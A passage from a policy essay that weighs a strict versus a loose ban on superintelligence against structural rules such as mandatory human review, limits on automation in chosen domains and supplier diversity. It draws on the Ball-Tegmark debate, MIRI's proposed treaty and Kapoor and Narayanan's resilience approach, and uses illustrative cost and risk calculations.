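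Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, made this charge in Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a recorded debate with MIT professor Max Tegmark. Ball argued that researchers can't learn whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. Under a ban, he said, only an officially approved group could do that work, which would amount to "a monopoly, perhaps a global governmental cartel". He also doubted that lawmakers could define superintelligence without outlawing systems people would want, such as one that solves the open problems in mathematics.

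Tegmark replied that a law doesn't need to define superintelligence. It could list the harms that society won't accept and require companies to show independent experts that their systems won't cause them, as drug makers do with side effects. Ball answered that nobody can prove a negative, and that aviation regulators check the parts of an aircraft instead of demanding proof that it will never crash. Tegmark's approach would suit the loose version better than the strict one. An expert panel can judge whether a system might help overthrow a government, but it would struggle to judge whether a pricing program, together with ten thousand other products, will leave people without influence.

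*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two leading figures at MIRI, has a companion website that answers the objection about state power. Its page *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* points out that states already ban chemical weapons and restrict nuclear technology without becoming totalitarian. The ban would bind governments as well as companies, so no state could keep superintelligence for itself. It need not intrude much on ordinary life as long as advanced AI requires huge numbers of special chips. But the page concedes that a consumer laptop might be enough in ten years if research on chips and algorithms continues, so it also calls for stopping that research.

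The structure of MIRI's proposed treaty is open to criticism. Its Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China, deciding unanimously. In Moon and Boudreaux's terms, the only decisive coalition would be those two governments together, and all other countries combined could not outvote them. A technical body would test new models and keep the details secret by default. As a last resort, the treaty would allow cyberattacks or military strikes on facilities developing superintelligence, so enforcement could itself start a war. MIRI replies that frightened states might attack such facilities anyway, and that the treaty gives them peaceful alternatives to try first. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk" but consider the present course more dangerous.

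Kapoor and Narayanan worry more about how controls grow. To keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, a government might first restrict chips, then downloadable models, then online access, and finally what researchers may publish. They ask supporters of such controls to say in advance where they would stop. In the past, the US government gave up most of its early restrictions on encryption software after court rulings and policy changes, but the surveillance powers that the FBI gained in response to terrorism with dynamite lasted. An earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to develop like earlier technologies.

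Their argument applies with most force to the strict version. A treaty on large clusters affects a limited number of sites, since 16 H100s have the capacity of roughly 50 to 160 ordinary computers. To stop people from running small general models, inspectors would have to examine the software on private machines and the connections between a firm's programs. The strict version would therefore leave less risk from AI if it worked, but would probably be easier to evade and more dangerous to enforce. Suppose, purely for illustration, that these are the figures for Christiano's 24 points, with g again set at 1:

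| | Strict version | Loose version |
|---|---|---|
| Retained fraction if the ban holds (f) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Chance that the ban fails (q) | 40% | 10% |
| Points left after evasion | 15.4 | 19.7 |
| Added risk from enforcement (e) | 3 points | 1 point |
| Total | 18.4 points | 20.7 points |

The strict version has an advantage of 9.6 points before accounting for evasion and enforcement. Accounting for them reduces the advantage to 2.3 points, which slightly more pessimistic assumptions about inspection would reverse.

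### Rules aimed at structure itself

Governments could also regulate the incentives and dependencies directly, whatever kind of AI people use. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting how far AI may act alone in particular domains, and restricting its ownership of assets and participation in markets. They also suggest taxing AI revenue to subsidise human work in key sectors. Rules on supplier diversity, which are not on their list, would address correlated failure.

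| Danger | Strict narrow-only ban | Rule aimed at structure |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders stop reviewing automated decisions | Almost no effect | Minimum review time for each decision |
| Police no longer need officers who might refuse an order | Small effect | Human staffing requirements and a ban on armed drones |
| Every bank uses the same credit-scoring system | Little effect, or makes it worse | Limit on each supplier's share of the market |
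| Machines learn new work faster than people can | Large effect | Protects only the jobs that the law names |
| Conversational assistants reshape beliefs and culture | Large effect | Small effect unless the rule limits the assistants themselves |

A rule requiring human decisions fails if a person can comply with a click, so it needs some measure of real attention. Suppose a lender makes 10,000 loan decisions a day and the law requires at least five minutes of review for each. It would need about 104 reviewers working eight hours a day. At $40 an hour, each review would cost $3.33, which is negligible for a mortgage but prohibitive for a $20 advance. Regulators would probably exempt small decisions, which firms delegate to software most readily. Even so, the rule would keep people in every bank who understand lending and could take over if the software failed.

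Limits on automation in chosen domains can be more selective than a ban on general models. A country that cared most about political leverage could keep its police, courts and army dependent on people while it automated its factories. The strict version already contains one such limit, because it reserves orchestration for people. That clause provides much of the version's protection for workers, and a government could adopt it while leaving general models legal. The clause would then be harder to enforce, since any general assistant can do the forbidden work.

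Supplier diversity makes small failures more frequent but total failures rarer. Suppose each credit-scoring system has a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure each year. If every bank uses the same system, the whole industry fails about once in a hundred years. If four suppliers each serve a quarter of the banks, some banks will have a failure in about four years out of a hundred. But if a tenth of failures have a cause common to all four systems, the whole industry will fail only about once in a thousand years. This trade-off is usually worthwhile when healthy banks can help customers of the others. The rule would have to cover the suppliers' cloud services and data too, or all four could still share a single point of failure.

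Kapoor and Narayanan favour a related approach, resilience, which means better defences and faster recovery across hospitals, power grids, schools and small firms. They developed it mainly to counter misuse, but it also suits correlated failures well, because quick repair prevents damage from accumulating. It helps much less against a slow loss of leverage, where nothing breaks and so nobody knows what to repair. They also admit that it requires many institutions to cooperate, which the US government has not been good at arranging.

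Structural rules are themselves vulnerable to competition between countries. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some states give up the economic benefits of AI to keep people in charge, the most powerful economies may end up in the states where people have the least influence. Aguirre doubts that ordinary regulation could hold at all against AGI, because companies would replace workers and governments would automate surveillance through permitted uses. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), by a group of RAND analysts, treats the two problems as interdependent. It argues that people need institutions in which they keep meaningful agency, and that they can build those only if rival powers are stable enough to allow it.

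A ban on general systems could help with this by reducing the disadvantage a country faces when it limits automation. Suppose a country requires people to make 40 of every 100 kinds of economic decision. If its rivals can automate 95 kinds with general AI, the country gives up the advantage of automation in 35. If its rivals have only narrow systems, and those cover 70 kinds, it gives up the advantage in 10. That gap would widen as narrow systems came to handle more kinds of decision, so the country would have to persuade its rivals to adopt similar rules in the meantime.
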